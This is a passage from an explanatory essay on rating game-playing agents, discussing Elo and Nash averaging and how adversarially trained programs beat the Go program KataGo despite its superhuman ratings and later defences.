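Lanctot and colleagues, who ran the experiment with eight clones, also tested ranking methods on the Atari results of eight players. Averaged over 10,000 rounds, Elo put about 1% of pairs in the wrong order and Nash averaging about 11%. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a voting-based method that fits ratings to reduce disagreements with the votes, did slightly better than Elo. However, they defined the "correct" order as the one that agreed best with the rankings from all the games. This favours methods that count the games equally over Nash averaging, which gives more weight to the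 most difficult games.

### Opponents missing from the pool

No weighting of the opponents in a pool can show how an agent would do against an opponent outside it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. The best program won almost all its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and most of them even when KataGo searched far more. Yet the program lost to amateur players. A rating based on games against ordinary opponents would have placed it below those amateurs and predicted that KataGo would beat it almost every time.

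Adding rival programs to the pool would not have revealed the weakness. KataGo's developer had rated it alongside Leela Zero and ELF, but both shared the weakness and neither had learned to exploit it. Wang and colleagues' program won a few percent of its games against each without training against them, far more than expected from its ordinary playing strength.

Nash averaging can overcorrect once such an opponent joins the pool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that KataGo beats an amateur 99.9% of the time, the amateur beats the adversary 90% of the time, and the adversary beats KataGo 95% of the time. Before the adversary joins, the amateur scores −1,200. Afterwards, the three form a cycle and all score zero. The equal scores correctly reflect that each player has an opponent that usually beats it, but they hide KataGo's enormous advantage over the amateur.

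Adding one adversary to a pool also tests for only one attack. KataGo's developer added examples of the weakness to its training, and later networks beat the original adversary nearly every time. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries that could beat the improved networks. One won slightly more than half its games against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo used much more search than it needs to play at a superhuman level. In a pool with the original adversary but not the new ones, the problem would have seemed to be solved.

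Tseng and colleagues then tried two other defences. In the first, they alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it for nine rounds. The final network rarely lost to the earlier adversaries, but a new one won about four games in five against it. That adversary won very few games when the network searched eight times as much, although another still won about two in five when the network searched even more. For the second defence, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network, and an adversary won most of its games against it too. The defences made successful attacks harder to find, but none stopped newly trained adversaries from winning.

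Researchers can add unusual opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's held-out agents, but they can include only strategies that a person or program has already found. KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years while enthusiasts and professionals used the program.

KataGo is still extremely strong in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by exploiting a known weakness, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is weaker evidence than Tseng and colleagues' tests, but those tests included no network newer than May 2024.
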